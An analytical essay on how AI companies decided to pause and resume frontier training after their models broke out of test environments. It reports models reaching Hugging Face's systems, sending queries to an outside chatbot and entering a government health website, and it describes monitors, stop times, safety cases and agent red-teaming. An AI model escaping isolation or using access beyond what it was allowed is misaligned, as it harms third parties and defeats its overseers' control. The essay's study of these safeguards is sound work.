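OpenAI has already had to decide what would be enough to resume training after a pause. In July, its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company also could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety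 policy. That policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires a model at this level to have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, even if the company never releases it.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it completed smaller runs and tests, according to tbreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments. The company also began requiring staff to pause a training run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

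On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, much longer than the August rule seems to allow.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system on purpose. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes both conditions. The pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days.

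These conditions were specific enough for engineers to check, so nobody had to settle how dangerous AI is in general. But the conditions only had to make training about as safe as the company had believed it was before the incident. Deciding whether to train a much more capable model is harder, because it doesn't depend on whether engineers have fixed one known fault.

Red-teaming is also hard to finish. OpenAI used AI agents to attack its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed the known weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it considered its safeguards adequate.

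OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the new system. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises its three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and monitorability |
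| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |
| Release | Customers and their systems | Alignment, filters and later investigation | None |

OpenAI relies on isolation at the research stage because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm there. If evidence of safety falls short, it may stop training or cancel a release. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that every research job using AI agents must have an approved safety case (a structured argument that it is safe enough).

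The safety case for the September run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and because OpenAI had written it down, the company could tell which part of the argument had failed. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the decision to resume three days later probably rested on something less rigorous.

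OpenAI also judged whether it had met its own terms. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside testers take part only before release. Other companies could fairly easily copy the rule against internet access during training, and evaluators with employee-level access could check that it was followed. Those companies would find it harder to copy OpenAI's judgement of when its safeguards are adequate.

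Anthropic reached a different conclusion in August. After incidents of its own, it said it would not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. The two companies' systems differ, so both could have been right. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a slowdown should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. If each company sets its own standards, outsiders can't tell whether the one that kept going was safer or just less strict.

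### Commercial pressure and competition law

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that is right, talking won't help much. But the companies' public statements fit another kind of game at least as well.

Suppose two companies each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. If a company that races alone gains only 2 points, because it fears an accident, each company prefers to slow down as long as it is confident that the other will. Discussion and inspections can create that confidence. If racing alone gains a company 4 points, it will break any agreement it can get away with breaking, so the agreement also needs penalties.

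Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which sounds like the second game. But they have a reason to sound cooperative in either game. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public, and investors will want growth. In September, OpenAI put off its offering for the year while it worked on safety, so at least one company has accepted a delay that its investors may not like.

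Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. This is plausible if everyone slows down by the same amount, but a company that slows down alone could lose customers within months.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A joint decision to delay new models could look like the work of a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. That seems right for sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but an agreement on when each company may train its next model is much closer to what the law forbids. Amodei wants the US government to help with coordination, which could reduce the legal risk. OpenAI has also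 asked for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). If such rules set the thresholds, the companies would not have to agree on them.

### Thresholds that move

A company may change a threshold when its models get close to it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics cited this in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety policy while it was trying to establish whether Astra had reached the policy's highest level.

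There are reasonable arguments for such changes. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones can overtake it, and the world may be no safer. Most of OpenAI's policy dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A company that has since learned how its models escape should be able to write better rules. Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as OpenAI's did for internet access.

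But a promise to pause is most useful when a company would lose a lot by keeping it, which is also when the company has the most reason to reinterpret it. A shared threshold would help because no company could change it alone. The companies could still loosen it together if they were all about to cross it. To guard against this, they could keep the old threshold in force until outside reviewers approve the new one.

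### Evidence that outsiders can't see

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to the company's internal data. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it thought the details could help other developers speed up.

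Rivals who are deciding whether to slow down need to know how fast Anthropic is moving, but the evidence that would convince them might also help them catch up. That risk is a good reason for secrecy, but it also makes agreement harder. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the evidence for it.

Amodei's plan would partly solve this by giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. If the same evaluators worked at several companies, they could report whether each had met a common threshold without passing on technical secrets. Each company would have to trust them not to leak anything, and the public would have to trust them not to become too friendly with the companies. It would probably help if someone else chose and paid them.

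### Companies outside the talks

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and that no private or public body should govern them all, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Part of this objection is strong. The three companies behind SAFA compete with Meta and with developers who publish their models for anyone to download. If these three write the rules, they may choose tests that suit their own way of working. Some people in the industry already worry that SAFA could keep such developers from helping to set the standards. Meta and many of these developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so they may later have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

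The argument about responsibility is weaker, because OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company that had not agreed to take part in the test. A company can't take full responsibility for a danger it discovers only after someone else has been harmed. There is also some disagreement within Meta, whose chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier".

Another objection comes from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This person told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations, without solving the problem. The industry has two such bodies but no shared threshold, which is consistent with that view.

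Chinese developers are not part of SAFA's working group, although some of their senior staff have signed scientists' statements on red lines. Their absence matters more for a long slowdown than for a short one. If Chinese companies were six months behind, American companies would lose about a quarter of their lead in a six-week pause, while a two-year pause would give Chinese companies time to overtake them. Donald Trump's government, which doesn't want to lose that lead, has also resisted calls to slow down.

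Amodei suggests starting with what rival governments could most easily accept, which is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A requirement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. The hardest step would be a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Inspectors could count missiles, but there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research inside a company.

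### What incidents contributed

The companies' positions moved closer during the same months that their models kept breaking out of test environments, so it is hard to tell how much the talks contributed. The incidents clearly mattered. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI revealed the breach, and each of OpenAI's two pauses followed a specific failure. The new rules also cover what went wrong, including network access, monitoring and how fast staff can stop a job.

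Companies also had reasons to pause other than security incidents. In June, before the breach, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, and it said its six-week delay in November was unrelated to any security incident. A public warning from an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September also put pressure on company leaders. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused in August.

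Discussion seems to have most influenced what the companies proposed to do together. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", and within days he accepted Amodei's idea of resident evaluators. An accident can convince two companies that they need better safeguards, but it is unlikely to lead both to the same plan for a standards body.

Meta is a rough comparison case. Its leaders followed the same incidents but did not join the talks on SAFA, and Zuckerberg still opposes common standards. If the incidents alone were enough to produce agreement, he should have moved closer to the others. But he may have stayed out of the talks because he already disagreed, which would make his position weak evidence about the effect of the talks.

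After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the Australian government announced on 10 November that it would pass mandatory safety rules and create a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The government has not yet decided which models the rules will cover, so the companies still have time to propose a threshold if they can agree on one.
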